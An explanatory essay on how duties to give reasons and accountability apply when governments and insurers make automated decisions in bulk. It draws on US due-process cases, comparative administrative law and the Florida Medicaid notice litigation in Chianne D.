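# Giving reasons and holding systems to account when automated decisions are made in bulk

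## What are reasons for, and what changes when decisions are made by the million?

A duty to give reasons legally requires a decision-maker to tell the person affected why it made its decision. The duty is easiest to apply when an official considers one file at a time. Benefit agencies instead practise mass adjudication, deciding very large numbers of individual claims under common rules, and insurers and lenders handle applications in much the same way. Software does a growing part of this work, which raises the question of how an organisation can still answer for its decisions.

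There are two broad models of accountability. Individual accountability means the organisation answers to each affected person. It gives reasons, allows an appeal and corrects the person's case if the decision was wrong. Systemic accountability means the organisation answers for how well the whole decision process performs, through measurement, audit, published rules and remedies that apply across the system. Most agencies do some of both and have to choose between them mainly when money or time runs short.

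The US Social Security Administration processed 2.3 million disability benefit claims in fiscal year 2025, 10% more than the year before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). Spending an hour writing individual reasons for each claim would take about 1,150 people working full-time for a year. That would be expensive but possible, so the dispute over giving reasons at this volume is partly about how valuable they are.

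It is harder to say how much of the decision-making AI does. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the federal government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Agencies marked 445 of them, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, as "high-impact", a label that FedScoop says covers uses that must meet minimum risk-management practices. These figures count tools, not decisions, so a voice bot for a call centre is one entry, and so is a program that summarises clinical data. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* found that only 1,818, about half of the total, had reached a pilot or full use. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, and the inventory does not cover the state agencies that run unemployment insurance.

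### The path of one claim

Someone who can no longer work applies at a local Social Security office, by telephone or, in some circumstances, online. Staff or software enter the answers in a database, and a mistake made here stays with the claim. The agency then sends any claim that depends on disability to a state office for a decision, as the Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026) describes. An examiner there collects medical records and applies the federal rules to them. So far in fiscal 2026, this first decision has taken about 195 days, with 852,875 claims waiting, according to the Social Security Administration's *COSS Letter to Senator Collins*.

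The claimant then receives a notice, a letter with the outcome and the stated reasons. A refused claimant generally has 60 days to ask for a fresh review by a different examiner. The next steps are a hearing before an administrative law judge, who is an official inside the agency, and then a request to the agency's Appeals Council. The claimant can go to a federal court only after completing these steps. Hearings alone take 266 days on average, and the whole process can take several years. The court reads the record that the agency compiled and decides whether the evidence and the stated reasons support the decision, rather than considering the claim afresh.

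Software can be used at any of these points. It can check income against a limit, score a claim for possible fraud, suggest an outcome or draft the letter. Social Security is moving claims into national workflows and adding automated tools. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* points out that the systems staff use also shape the record that courts later rely on. A judge may never see a fact if the staff's screen has no field for it.

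### What reasons do

In 2017 the English Court of Appeal held that a council committee should have explained why it approved a football stadium on protected land against a planning officer's advice. Lord Justice Elias listed the purposes of giving reasons, in a passage that Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017) quotes. He said that reasons focus the decision-maker's mind, promote public confidence, help people work out whether to challenge the decision, and respect the individual's interest in understanding it. In *Reasoned Administration*, Mashaw (2007) found much the same list in American and European law. These purposes are worth considering separately, because a letter giving reasons can serve some of them well and others badly.

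A person deciding whether to appeal needs to know before the deadline, in words they can understand, which fact and which rule led to the refusal. In a 1987 case that Mashaw cites, the European Court of Justice held that people must be able to decide "whether there is any point in their applying to the courts". A letter that gives "insufficient medical evidence" as the reason is little help with that decision if the claimant cannot tell which record was missing.

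A reviewing court cares a great deal about when reasons were given. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) recounts that American courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, partly so that those grounds do not shift during the case. When a Secretary of Transportation settled the route of a highway without recording why, the US Supreme Court refused to rely on affidavits written for the lawsuit, calling them "post hoc" rationalisations. A technical file that no claimant could read might fully satisfy a court. In Canada, though, one document has to serve both the claimant and the court. *The Vavilov Framework II*, from Administrative Law Matters, explains that the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 *Vavilov* judgment treats reasons as the main way to show affected parties and courts that a decision is reasonable.

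Having to give reasons disciplines officials before anyone reads those reasons. An official who knows that a written explanation must follow tends to slow down and to prefer outcomes that will survive a challenge. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) put this pressure at the centre of their account in *The Case Against Explainability*. They conclude that it disappears when software decides, since a model has no reputation to lose and no fear of reversal.

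Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, answers the common retort that human minds are black boxes too by arguing that this is exactly why the law requires people to give reasons. Those reasons are meant to defend the result in a way others can test, not to report an official's thoughts accurately. Large systems divide the work among people who set goals, write the criteria and apply them to cases. When a model makes the decisions, Strandburg suggests, the law could require the people who chose its training data and target to explain their choices. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues suspect that this would have only a weak effect on designers, but they say this is a guess and call for more study.

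Mashaw's own concern is respect. He argues that officials who use power without giving reasons treat a person as a mere object of the law: "Unreasoned coercion denies our moral agency." On this view, people are owed reasons even when they cannot appeal. *Vavilov* tends to support this. Daly's *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law* stresses the passages in which the court links reasons to proof that the decision-maker listened, and demands more of those reasons when the consequences are especially harsh.

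Whether Mashaw is right affects whether statistics could ever take the place of reasons. American and European courts usually defend reasons as a way to get lawful and accurate decisions. On that view, an agency that proved its accuracy with statistics might fairly stop writing letters to explain each decision, because it would have a better way to get the same result. If the state owes each person reasons regardless, it must give them however accurate its decisions are.

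Reasons also make similar cases easier to compare. If an examiner refuses unemployment benefit because "a part-time student is not available for work", that reason applies to other part-time students too, and the next one can hold the office to it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, whom Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote, describes reasons in this way, as rules or principles broader than the decision itself. This may be the most useful feature of reasons in an office with thousands of examiners, because supervisors can see when two examiners treat the same facts differently, and those who write the criteria can coordinate with those who apply them. Strandburg thinks people underrate the use of explanation for this kind of coordination.

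Giving reasons takes time. Elias accepted that having to give reasons fit for lawyers' scrutiny might overburden decision-makers, and Joanna Bell (2019), in *Reason-Giving in Administrative Law*, cites the worry that in some settings the burden would be "intolerable". Most commentators have answered that this supports making exceptions rather than withholding reasons generally. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, would make exceptions for simple matters with low stakes, such as an online application for a fishing licence. Refusing a disability claim has much higher stakes, so that exception would not cover it.

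### Three things people call an explanation

Suppose an unemployment office uses a model to flag doubtful claims, and an examiner refuses a flagged claim. Three different statements might be called an explanation.

An office that denies a claim for unemployment benefits can give three kinds of reason. The first is the legal ground, which is that the statute bars people who left work without good cause and the office finds that this claimant did. The second is the justification, which defends that finding from the evidence, for instance by explaining why the office believed the employer's letter over the claimant's account of harassment. The third is the causal account of how the software produced its output, perhaps that a short spell in the job and an earlier disputed claim pushed the score over a threshold. Any one of these can be correct while the others are missing or false.

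Lawyers mostly want the ground and the justification. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, describes a justification as the facts of the case and the relevant provisions, joined by an argument that both the affected person and a supervising body can follow. Engineers mostly supply causal accounts, often as a list of how much each input contributed to the output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes that such a list does not by itself amount to a legal or ethical justification. Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in Algorithms* gives the example of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant whom a risk-scoring program rated as high-risk. Loomis's criminal record may explain the rating, but it justifies the rating only if a past record is a suitable basis for predicting crime, which is open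 to argument.

A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision, whereas an unfaithful one only sounds plausible. Brandes separates four questions that people tend to confuse: whether a record of a decision has all its required parts, whether the parts are specific enough to use, whether they are true, and whether the decision was right. Software can settle only the first. Brandes made 164 defective versions of three invented records and ran them through an automatic format check. The check caught every version that lacked a required field and missed all the rest. It also passed a record whose claim, rule and route of challenge were blank, and it passes false records as well.

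Brandes also looked at 25 real statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under European law after restricting content. Eighteen gave a ground for the restriction but no free-text explanation of why the item fell under the rule. The sample is tiny, and a language model did the coding, with one author checking it.

### Rules, predictions and generated text

The difficulty of explaining an automated decision depends on the kind of software behind it.

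Some systems apply written rules. A programmer translates the regulations into code, such as a test of whether monthly income exceeds a limit, and the computer can in principle print every step it took. Failures come from the translation. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) recounts how programmers put wrong rules into American benefit systems, more often by mistake or inattention than by design, and how the systems then cut or ended people's benefits without explanation. A printout of the steps would have shown accurately what the code did, but someone would have had to compare it with the statute to notice that no legislature had passed the rule.

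Predictive systems score new cases by their resemblance to past ones, using a model fitted by machine learning rather than a rule that someone wrote. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) identify two obstacles to explaining these models. A model can be inscrutable, because it combines too many factors in ways too complex for a person to inspect. It can also be nonintuitive, because the pattern it relies on makes no sense as a reason even when explained. In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers*, Bernard Bell (2021) argues that relying on such patterns is hard to reconcile with the principle that officials judge people individually.

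Strandburg also points out that the available data may not match the question the decision-maker needs to answer. A judge deciding on bail wants to know the chance of a serious crime, but the records may show arrests for any crime. A model trained on those records predicts such arrests, however well it performs. An official who receives only a score also can't tell whether the model took account of an unusual fact in the file, so it is hard to know when to depart from the score.

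Unlike the other systems, language models can produce a fluent page of reasons. Pasquale discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google service in unemployment appeals. The software would use hearing transcripts and documents to recommend an outcome and supply the analysis, and a human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

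A persuasive text can have no connection with what produced the recommendation. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite early evidence from 2023 that GPT-4 gave coherent explanations even for wrong answers, and that step-by-step reasoning from language models could systematically misstate what had driven a prediction. Pasquale's objection would stand even if every draft were accurate, because a referee who merely signs has not considered the case.

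### Answering to whom?

The political scientist Mark Bovens, whom Brandes quotes, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the individual model, the forum is the claimant, backed by an appeal body or a court. Advocates of the systemic model would make a regulator, a legislature or the public the forum. Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, whom Strandburg quotes, argue that institutions should justify their choices about machine learning "not to individuals, but to empowered regulators" or similar public bodies.

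Engstrom and Ho (2019), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, offer a concrete version in which an agency that automates would have to set aside a random set of cases for staff to decide by hand. Because the cases are chosen at random, a marked gap between the staff's results and the machine's suggests that they decide differently, not that they received different claims. The gap does not show which of them is right, but the agency, the courts and the public can use it to decide where to investigate. Many agencies already do something related, known as quality control, when they re-check a sample of their own decisions.

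Cost favours this approach. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that a letter of reasons serves one claimant, while an agency can often reuse an evaluation of the whole system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. Caputo also distinguishes understanding a decision from knowing which official or institution is responsible for it. An audit needs both if its findings are to reach someone responsible.

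But a system with a good track record can still make an unsound decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes the general point that the case for trusting a model's output rests on its overall record, whereas contesting a decision means dealing with that decision. If a system is right 95 times in 100, that may be an excellent reason to keep using it, but the five people whose cases it gets wrong cannot tell from the figure that they are among the five.

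## How much explanation does the law demand when decisions are made in bulk?

American law on this question begins with due process, the constitutional requirement that the state follow a fair procedure before it takes someone's life, liberty or property. A fair procedure normally includes notice and a chance to be heard. More than a century ago, in two disputes over property taxes in Denver, the Supreme Court worked out who gets that chance.

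### Individual facts and general rules

In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Denver had paved a street and taxed the owners of the land beside it to cover the cost. The owners objected in writing that the tax was far too high and that some of the land gained nothing from the paving. The city had announced that its council would hear such complaints, but the council met in a special session without telling the owners and confirmed the tax in full. The Court declared the tax void. It held that a hearing must let people support their objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal", so the chance to object in writing was not enough.

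A few years later two state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%, and a company that owned land there complained that it had had no chance to be heard first. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), where Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "there must be a limit to individual argument" if government is to go on. The state could have doubled the tax rate without hearing any taxpayers. People who live under a general rule have to rely on their power, direct or remote, over those who make it.

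Holmes distinguished the paving case because it concerned a small number of people, each exceptionally affected on individual grounds. Mass adjudication has the second feature without the first. A disability agency, for example, decides a very large number of claims, but each depends on one person's health and working life. If the right to a hearing depended on how few people were affected, no claimant would have one.

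The U.S. Supreme Court took a different view of large caseloads in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City had been stopping welfare payments before holding full hearings. The Court required the city to send recipients notice "detailing the reasons" and to let them speak and question witnesses before it stopped their payments. The official deciding the case then had to state the reasons and point to the evidence, but did not have to write a full opinion. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that more than nine million Americans received public assistance and that the ruling would make it harder to run. The majority accepted that some departments had very heavy caseloads, but treated this as a reason to keep the hearing simple rather than skip it.

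The Court found no fault with New York's notices themselves. The city sent a letter and had a caseworker meet the recipient to go over the precise questions about eligibility. The Court thought this combination was probably the most effective available. An office that automates the letter and drops the meeting can't rely on that part of the ruling.

### A grid for disability claims

An agency can still decide part of each claim by general rule. To get US disability benefits, people must be unable to do their old job or any other substantial work that exists in the national economy. Before 1978 the agency relied on vocational experts, who testified at hearings about the jobs a claimant could do, and critics complained that the experts treated similar people differently. The agency then published a grid that determines, for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience,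 whether it must find that suitable jobs exist in significant numbers.

Carmen Campbell was a 52-year-old hotel maid with a bad back, a limited education and experience only of unskilled work. An administrative law judge found that she could still do light work, applied the grid and refused her disability claim. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this method in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The agency had to decide what Campbell could physically do from the evidence at her hearing, but it could determine once, for all claimants, how many jobs of a given type exist in the country. People had filed about 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 1981, and more than a quarter of a million of them required a hearing. The Court said that arguing about jobs afresh each time would hinder "an already overburdened agency", a line the Social Security Administration quotes in its summary of the case.

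The justices relied on two safeguards. The agency had adopted the grid through public rulemaking, which gave outsiders a chance to test its facts. Claimants could also offer evidence that the grid did not apply to them, and the agency then had to consider their particular limitations. Campbell later applied again, and the agency found her disabled from January 1981.

### Which side of the line is an algorithm on?

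Usually it is on both. For example, a program might refuse housing benefit to anyone with a monthly income above $2,000. The limit is a general rule, and an applicant has no more right to a hearing about it than Denver's landowners had about the 40%. Anyone who objects to the limit has to turn to politics or challenge the whole system in court. But whether a particular applicant really earned $2,100 last month is an individual fact, and the applicant must be able to dispute it.

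Predictive models are harder to classify. A model's weights resemble a rule because they apply to everyone, but an agency may want to use the model for the finding that Campbell's hearing was held to make. Suppose a model estimates from age, postcode and past claims that a claimant with a bad back can probably do light work. That estimate would replace evidence about the claimant's own back. *Heckler* gives little support for this, because the judge used the grid only after deciding what Campbell could do.

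The agency could publish the model and take comments on it, as it did with the grid. That would help with the choice of data and weights, but it would do less for a claimant who thinks the model doesn't fit their case. Anyone can see whether a grid has their age and education right, but a claimant who doesn't know what a model took into account will find it hard to show that it overlooked something. Developers also retrain models, and an agency can hardly hold a public consultation on every version.

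Holmes's argument also assumed that the public has some power over whoever makes the rule. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), Ferrari Zumbini drew on national reports from Europe, China and the United States to argue that authorities increasingly exercise their discretion in advance, through the system's design. If a contractor picks the threshold and nobody publishes it, voters have little say over it, and the case for refusing individual hearings is weaker than it was for a tax that state boards set openly.

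Conticelli, in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, expects American courts to treat fixed-rule programs and learning systems alike when someone complains that an agency hid the grounds for its decision. That seems right, since a person who gets no reasons can't tell why the agency decided as it did, whichever kind of software it used.

### Weighing the value of reasons against their cost

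A right to fair procedure doesn't specify how much procedure is required. American courts decide this using a test that the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court considers how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would help. It weighs these against the public interest, including the money and staff time the safeguard would take.

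Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the agency wrote that his condition had improved and his benefits would stop. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back. He later sued, claiming a right to a hearing before the payments ended, and lost. The Court thought that disability benefits were less vital than welfare because they do not depend on financial need, and that most cases depended on medical reports that doctors could put in writing. It said that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" shapes the rules of due process. So even an individual's right to a prior hearing depends partly on how the system performs on average. Justice William Brennan dissented, noting evidence that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and were all sleeping in one bed.

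Written reasons were nevertheless an important part of why the Court allowed the agency to stop payments before holding a hearing. The agency first told each person its tentative conclusion and reasons, summarised the evidence, gave access to the file and invited a reply. An agency that cuts its reasons to a single line removes one of the protections that made the rest of the procedure acceptable.

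The Court did not assign numbers to the factors it weighed, saying only that the extra cost of hearings "would not be insubstantial". It gave limited weight to reversal rates, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. The parties' figures for those rates ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% of appealed reconsideration decisions.

An invented example shows how the balance might come out when the question is whether to give reasons, and how volume changes it. A state health programme sends notices that end people's cover without saying which fact led to the decision. Reprogramming the system to include that fact would cost $2 million. Suppose that 1 recipient in 200 would then spot a mistake and keep cover worth $4,000. The expected benefit is $4,000 divided by 200, or $20 a notice. Staff could instead write the reasons by hand, at $50 a notice.

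| Notices sent | Cost per notice of reprogramming | Cost per notice of handwritten reasons | Expected benefit per notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $400 | $50 | $20 |
| 100,000 | $20 | $50 | $20 |
| 500,000 | $4 | $50 | $20 |

Reprogramming would cost the state $2 million whatever the number of notices. It would prevent $10 million of wrongful losses at half a million notices but only $100,000 at 5,000, and it would break even at 100,000. Handwritten reasons would cost more than the losses they prevent at any volume, though below 40,000 notices they would cost less than reprogramming. High volume is therefore a good argument against handwritten letters but a poor one against better software. *Chianne D.*, a federal lawsuit over Florida's Medicaid notices, raised a dispute about what such letters must contain.

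The result depends heavily on the guess of 1 in 200. If 1 recipient in 80 kept their cover, handwritten reasons would break even too. The state could also write by hand only to people who ask. If 1 in 50 of those people kept their cover, each letter would be worth $80, well above its cost. But people who do not know why they lost their cover may not realise that it is worth asking.

The calculation also leaves out values that can't be priced, such as the respect for people that, in Mashaw's view, obliges the state to give them reasons. *Mathews* leaves some room for such values, since the Court said that financial cost alone does not determine whether due process requires a procedure.

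### Explanations that arrive later

Software makes it easy to produce an explanation months after a decision. Lawyers call the American rule against such late reasons *Chenery*, after a 1943 U.S. Supreme Court case. The Court was reviewing an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission against managers who had bought shares in their company while it was reorganising. The commission had relied on principles that it thought courts had already established for people in positions of trust, but the justices found that no such principle covered the purchases. In court the commission offered a better argument, based on its long experience of reorganisations. Because it had not relied on that experience when it made the order, the Court judged the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

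The justices were concerned about who gets to decide. Congress had given the judgement to the commission, so a court that thought up good reasons for the order would have been making the decision itself. The justices said they were not demanding "artistic refinement" in the commission's reasons.

A person who wins on this ground gets a fresh decision, which may be the same as the old one. After the case was sent back, the commission rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in 1947.

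Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim in March based on a model's score, and the notice says only that the claimant is ineligible. In September, facing a lawsuit, the office runs a tool that lists the factors behind the score. According to Brandes, the Supreme Court said in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on a reason it gave at the time but may not provide new ones. The word "ineligible" gives the office very little to elaborate on. If the notice had mentioned unreported income from January, a fuller account in September would probably be acceptable.

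The office might reply that its list describes what the model did in March, so nothing in it is new. That is a decent argument if the office kept the same version of the model and the same data, and can show that the tool is accurate. Even then, the list explains the score, but the court wants to know the ground on which the office acted. If developers have retrained the model since March, the tool may describe a different model. It would be worse still to have the file written up by a language model that had no part in the decision, because its text would be a new justification.

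It has become less clear how often a court must send back a badly explained decision. The Food and Drug Administration denied more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarette products, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). An appeals court set the denials aside because it thought the agency had used criteria inconsistent with its own earlier guidance. The U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the denials were lawful in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). According to The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025), the justices unanimously told the appeals court to reconsider the harmless error rule, under which a court overlooks mistakes that did no damage.

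That rule fits awkwardly with *Chenery*. The law blog Notice & Comment points out that in 2009 the Supreme Court told judges to apply the ordinary harmless error rule to agencies, without mentioning *Chenery*. In *Calcutt*, a later case, it required courts to send decisions back in all but the most exceptional circumstances, without mentioning harmless error. The 2025 ruling gives only partial guidance. The Regulatory Review explains that a court may not need to send a case back if the error had no bearing on the decision's procedure or substance. But an agency can't necessarily avoid having the case sent back by showing that it would have reached the same result anyway.

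This matters for mass adjudication. If "we would have refused you anyway" were always a good enough answer, an agency could defend an unexplained refusal by arguing that the outcome was right. The claimant would have to show that it was wrong without having known the reasons.

### How other countries handle it

Ferrari Zumbini's survey found general agreement that using an algorithm does not excuse an authority from giving reasons. The project's researchers asked national experts about a hypothetical restaurant owner who applies for a pandemic bonus on a website and is told only that she is not entitled to it. Nearly all the legal systems would treat this unexplained refusal as unlawful. But the systems still differ in some large ways, and German law has an exception specifically for bulk decisions.

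Under section 39(2) no. 3 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority need not give reasons when it issues similar decisions in large numbers or uses automatic equipment to issue them, unless the circumstances of the individual case call for reasons. A routine bill that matches a person's own declaration may therefore need no explanation, while an unexpected refusal usually will. This condition probably explains why people in Germany may still challenge an automated decision with missing or superficial reasons, as Ferrari Zumbini reports. The German code on social benefits contains a similar exception but lets people demand written reasons within a year, like the state in the example that writes only to those who ask.

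Ferrari Zumbini describes countries in the civil law tradition, where codes rather than past judgments are the main source of law, as suspicious of reasons first given during a lawsuit. Germany is at least a partial exception, because Section 45 of the same Act allows an authority to supply missing reasons while a court is still examining the facts. This is much more lenient than *Chenery*.

English judges have never recognised a general duty to give reasons. Conticelli notes that the duty depends on fairness in the circumstances, and that when it applies, as in the stadium case where Lord Justice Elias listed the purposes of reasons, the reasons must be clear and adequate. A heavy caseload can therefore count against requiring detailed reasons, but English common law has no special exemption for bulk decisions. For many welfare benefits, regulations let claimants ask for a written statement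 of reasons. English courts may also accept clarifications during a lawsuit, although Ferrari Zumbini finds the line between a clarification and a new reason very blurred. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's data-protection rules on automated decisions but not the common law on reasons.

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions, with no exception for volume or automation. It binds only the EU's own institutions and agencies, so someone refused a national benefit cannot rely on it directly. National authorities must, however, follow a similar general principle when they apply EU law. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, which predates the final version of the EU's AI Act, concluded that the Article 41 duty is a useful starting point when EU bodies rely on AI but leaves several aspects unclear. The AI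 Act and data-protection law offer separate rights to an explanation.

In *Vavilov*, Canada's Supreme Court did not require reasons for every decision. Whether fairness requires them depends on the context. Judges must read an agency's reasons in light of the record and the kind of institution that wrote them, and should not expect them to resemble a court judgment. That leaves room for short letters in high-volume work. But if the reasons have a fundamental gap, a court should not ordinarily fill it with reasons of its own. This rule is close to *Chenery*, and under it a fluent explanation from the government's lawyers, or their software, would be of limited use.

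France deals with the problem partly by restricting which algorithms an authority may use before it makes any decisions. In 2018 its Constitutional Council accepted that an authority may base an individual decision on an algorithm alone, on several conditions. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm, must not leave an internal appeal to the algorithm alone, and must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

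This does not rule out machine learning, because an authority could train a model, test it and freeze it before use. The requirement for a detailed explanation is harder to meet, because a frozen model can be just as difficult to understand as one that keeps changing. Since 2016, French law has also allowed people to ask for the rules behind an algorithmic decision. Ferrari Zumbini's survey still ranks those rights among the strongest in the countries it covers, and reports that other countries have moved in the same direction. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court gave the non-profit Civio access to the source code of a program that determines who can receive a welfare subsidy. Italy passed a law the same year that requires public authorities to keep their use of AI traceable and understandable.

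In Australia the right to reasons comes mainly from statutes, and a claimant may first have to show that someone made a decision. In the 2018 case *Pintarich*, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in settlement of a tax debt, including interest. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office then asked for more interest. The Federal Court held, by majority, that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The officer responsible for the letter had not decided to waive the interest, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, warning that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation.

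The case was about a favourable letter, but the same reasoning could leave someone who receives an unfavourable letter with no decision to challenge. Some Australian statutes, including the one on social security administration, avoid this by treating a computer's output as the official's own decision. Where no such provision applies, people have fewer alternatives than in Europe. Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, point out that Australia has no federal human rights charter, so litigants must rely on ordinary administrative law.

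Conticelli describes a similar argument by a Dutch authority, which at first denied that it had made a decision when its online form refused someone pandemic support. The District Court of Amsterdam held that the response on the screen was a decision, which made internal review and appeal possible. The Dutch approach seems much better than the Australian one, under which an agency could escape the duty to explain its decisions by taking its staff out of the process.

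## Can standard notices give people real reasons?

Agencies that accept their duty to give reasons usually use reason codes when they make decisions in bulk. A reason code is a short standard phrase that software takes from a list and prints in a notice as the reason for the decision. In *Chianne D. v. Harris*, federal courts had to decide whether such phrases satisfied due process in letters Florida sent to people losing Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

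During the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep people on Medicaid even if they stopped qualifying. That arrangement ended in March 2023, and over the next year Florida rechecked more than four million people. The state later said nearly 500,000 had lost cover. Chianne D. and others sued in August 2023 on behalf of everyone who had lost cover because of their income and received a letter without the figures. The trial judge, Marcia Morales Howard, ruled for them on 6 January 2026 in the Middle District of Florida's 273-page *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026). Howard wrote that the legal question was not close and that the ruling was long because the letters were so confusing.

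### How Florida's system wrote the letters

A caseworker checked each person's details and entered their income. A mainframe from 1991 then worked out whose income counted, converted it to a monthly amount and compared it with a limit. The limits depend on household size and on the person's category, such as parent, pregnant woman or child of a certain age.

If someone on Medicaid had too much income, the caseworker saw that result on a screen and pressed enter. The computer then tested the person for a programme called Medically Needy, which starts paying each month only once the person's medical bills reach a set amount. While setting this up, the computer deleted the original calculation, including the income limit and the correct reason code. The caseworker then had to close the old cover and type in a reason code by hand. An official with 38 years at the department testified that the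 software filled in this code automatically, but a manager from Deloitte, the contractor that maintains the system, explained that it did not.

Overnight, another program collected the codes and merged each household's decisions into one letter, using templates from 2009. The department printed about 100,000 notices a day across its benefit programmes, and caseworkers did not read them before they went out.

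The department had about 576 codes for Medicaid, and it used 86 of them to tell people they were ineligible. A caseworker could enter up to three codes but could not change the wording. Code 241 was the right code for people with too much income, but the department also allowed staff to use several others.

| Code | Meaning of the printed phrase until December 2023 | Problem for someone who lost cover over income |
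|---|---|---|
| 241 | Household income is too high | Accurate, but gives no figures |
| 227 | A household member still qualifies under a different Medicaid group | The other group might be Medically Needy |
| 249 | The person gets the same type of help from another programme | Medically Needy is not the same type of help |
| 290 | Eligibility requirements not met | Does not identify the requirement |
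| 374 | Nobody in the household is eligible | Does not identify the requirement |

One department document told staff not to use code 249 when moving someone to Medically Needy, but a senior official testified that they could. The same official, explaining why staff kept choosing code 227, said that "sometimes your fingers do the talking". Caseworkers had a target of 400 to 600 cases a month and little training on the codes. The department had previously reviewed a selection of cases each month to check whether the decision was right and whether the letter was in the right language, but nobody checked the reason code.

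In December 2023 the department rewrote several of the phrases. Codes 290 and 374 now gave the reason for losing cover as income "and/or a change in your household circumstances". When a lawyer asked the senior official how someone who received code 374 could tell which requirement they had failed, the official replied that "they wouldn't be able to know".

### What the letters left out

Chianne D.'s letter of April 2023 had several sections with the same few titles. One section listed a child as ineligible for Medicaid, although another showed that the state had found the child eligible. Officials explained at trial that each section covered a different category of Medicaid, and that a section about a parent could also list the children. The letter did not include this explanation. The section ending Medicaid for some of the family gave the reason as code 249, the code for getting the same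 help elsewhere, and then cited a law on cash assistance, which is unrelated to Medicaid. Other letters had a row of Xs in place of a citation.

The letters also omitted the income the state had counted, the household size and the income limit, and they rarely identified the category. These omissions could hide quite different mistakes.

Suppose a mother earns $2,000 a month before deductions and pays $150 towards health insurance. The income limit for her household is $1,900. Florida's rules exclude the insurance payment, so her countable income is $1,850 and she qualifies. But one of the state's income databases showed only gross pay, and until December 2023 the state's application form didn't ask about such deductions. If a caseworker entered $2,000, she would lose her cover. A letter telling her only that her income was too high would give her little reason to suspect a mistake. If the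 letter included the $2,000 figure, she could see that the state had counted her insurance payment. She could also spot a typing error, or fortnightly wages recorded as weekly.

The category in which a person is assessed matters just as much. Florida lets women keep Medicaid for 12 months after a pregnancy ends, even if their income rises. The state's computer system had a known fault that sometimes ended this cover after two months and then tested the woman as an ordinary parent. If her income was above the limit for parents, a letter with the correct income and limit could persuade her that the state was right. She also needed to know that the state had moved her to another category.

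### The state's defence

Florida argued that due process required much less. The Middle District of Florida's *Order on Motion to Stay* (2026) summarises the state's position that a notice was sufficient if it told people their cover was ending, gave a reason and told them they had a right to a hearing. According to *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), a fact sheet from the Florida Health Justice Project, one of the groups representing the families, the state said it had no duty to recite individual facts or explain the law. It reasoned that the public is presumed to know the law and that people could get the details from a call centre or local office.

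The argument about knowing the law has some precedent. The US Supreme Court held in 1999 that authorities need not tell each person about remedies that published statutes already describe. Howard accepted that people can learn how to appeal from published rules, but pointed out that a family cannot learn from them what income the state counted. Florida's published table of limits was also very hard to use. Its "family size" column did not mean the size of the family, and until around the time of the trial its title did not mention that the amounts were monthly. Howard wrote that the court understood the table only after hearing a significant amount of testimony about it.

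The call centre was a more practical answer, and the trial produced detailed figures on it. In April 2024 people made about 1.97 million calls, of which about 1.38 million included a request for a live agent. The system played a busy message and disconnected 744,000 of these callers before they could join a queue. They made up 54% of those who asked for an agent, which is the widely quoted figure, and about 38% of all calls. Of the callers who joined a queue, 31% hung up or lost the connection while waiting. An agent answered 444,319 callers, or 32% of those who had asked for one.

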